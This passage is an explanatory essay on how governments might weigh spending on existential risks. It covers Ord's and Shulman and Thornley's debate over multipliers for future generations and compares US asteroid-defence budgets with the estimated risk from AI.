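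The weight can also change which risks get funded. By Ord's estimates, a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening this century, but only a 0.1% chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential. So about one such war in 50 would mean losing the future generations. If nuclear war and an AI catastrophe would kill similar numbers of living people, equal cuts in the two risks are worth the same when only living people count. With a multiplier of 3, the cut in AI risk is worth almost three times as much. A government with a fixed budget would then move money from nuclear safety to AI.

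In comments on the paper, Ord disagreed with the argument about sacrifice. Thinking that everybody matters equally, whatever their race or country, doesn't commit us to giving up almost everything for strangers, because most people accept limits on what morality can demand, and especially on what we may force others to give up. The same limits can apply to sacrifices for future people. Loyalty to earlier generations could also lead someone to think it especially bad to be the generation that ends humanity, without adding up trillions of future lives.

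Ord's own advice was modest. He suggested that the world raise its spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, to more than it spends on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term goal. He thought this was close to Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, which he took as about 2% of a year's American GDP. They replied that the $400 billion covers ten years. That is about 0.13% of GDP a year, so Ord's longer-term goal is roughly eight times larger as a share of output.

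Shulman and Thornley accepted that longtermist views can include limits, but objected that a government can't use them to decide where to stop. An official needs to know how much a project must reduce the risk for each $1 billion it costs, and can get that figure from cost-benefit analysis but not from a general belief in limited sacrifice.

Ord doubted that cost-benefit analysis justifies as much as Shulman and Thornley hoped. If the package as a whole only just passes, its less effective parts probably fail. The case is also harder to make for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and, by Ord's estimate, values a life at about a fifth as much, so if Britain paid for the whole package, the benefit to British people would be about 25 times smaller. Shulman and Thornley answered that their main calculation was deliberately cautious, and that countries could agree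 to share the cost. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

Counting future people could change the verdict in Ord's example. Under Shulman and Thornley's more generous assumptions, the package returns about $20 for each dollar America spends, so Britain alone would get back about 80 pence for each pound. If the package mainly prevented extinction, a multiplier of 1.25 for future people would be enough for Britain to break even. Under the cautious assumptions, the package returns about $1.60 per dollar, and Britain would need a multiplier of about 15.

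### Does a partial weight give governments a figure?

A partial weight gives officials the figure that Shulman and Thornley ask for. For the United States, $1 billion is about $3 per person. Dividing by $10 million a life and then by the multiplier gives the smallest cut in extinction risk that is worth the money:

| Weight on future people | Multiplier | Cut in risk needed per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
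| None | 1 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| One generation added | 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| Britain's official time preference, 0.5% | 5.7 | 1 in 19 million |
| Equal weight, with a million years to come | 25,000 | 1 in 83 billion |

A stated partial weight for future people is as definite as the figure that cost-benefit analysis gives for living people. A government could publish its multiplier, as Britain publishes its rate of time preference, and officials could apply it to every project that affects extinction risk. So Shulman and Thornley's objection holds against a longtermism that only says sacrifice has limits, but not against one that states a partial weight.

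The partial weight doesn't resolve their worry about voters, though. They would base the weight on how much people are willing to pay for future generations, and want longtermists to commit to staying within that amount, because voters who fear that longtermists will go too far may shut them out. Ord replied that elected leaders may also persuade people to go further than they want to, as leaders did in ending slavery. Both positions allow a multiplier that a government proposes and voters accept.

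Even a low multiplier can justify a large budget. Jones values removing a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, which exceeds a year's GDP per person even though it counts only living people. Governments would therefore need a separate limit on total spending at any multiplier, including 1.

### What countries pay to stop asteroids

Surveys and moral arguments can't show what voters would fund, but budgets for another extinction risk, asteroid impacts, offer some evidence. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but then provided little money for the search. Serious funding for deflecting asteroids began in 2015. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, and about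 $300 million in 2025.

Her calculation of what this implies about the value of a life goes as follows:

1. Without any defence, the yearly chance of an asteroid fatal to the United States, or to a substantial part of it, is about 2.4 in a million.
2. She guesses that the programme has halved this, which over ten years cuts the chance by 12 in a million.
3. At a generous total cost of $3 billion, 340 million Americans pay about $9 each.
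4. Paying $9 for a cut of 12 in a million implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, compared with Jones's $7.5 million.

About two fifths of the risk in the first step comes from asteroids that would destroy a city, not the whole country. Leaving those out raises the implied value of a life to about $1.2 million. But Chevalier thinks the halving is permanent, given some continued spending on surveillance, and counting more than ten years of benefit would lower the figure again. At $1.2 million a life, the $9,000 programme has a break-even of about 7% if only living people count. Americans don't seem to be paying anything extra for later generations here, and they are paying much less than usual to protect themselves.

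Low spending on asteroid defence doesn't prove that people care little about it. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence, and 60% thought it should be the agency's highest priority. Spending could also be low because voters misjudge very small probabilities and countries wait for others to pay, as discussed earlier. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and Chevalier finds that other countries spend a negligible amount.

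Asteroids are also an easier problem. Astronomers can track a particular object and calculate whether it will hit, and engineers can test ways to deflect it. Nobody can do the equivalent for an AI catastrophe, so voters might reasonably pay less for AI safety than for asteroid defence, even if the estimated risks were the same.

But the estimated risk from AI is far higher. The chance of an asteroid impact that could collapse civilisation is about 1 in 700,000 a year, or 0.0014% per decade. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10%, spread over a century, is about 1% per decade, more than 700 times higher. Yet Chevalier reported in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept asteroid spending in the 2026 budget while cutting government spending on AI risk.
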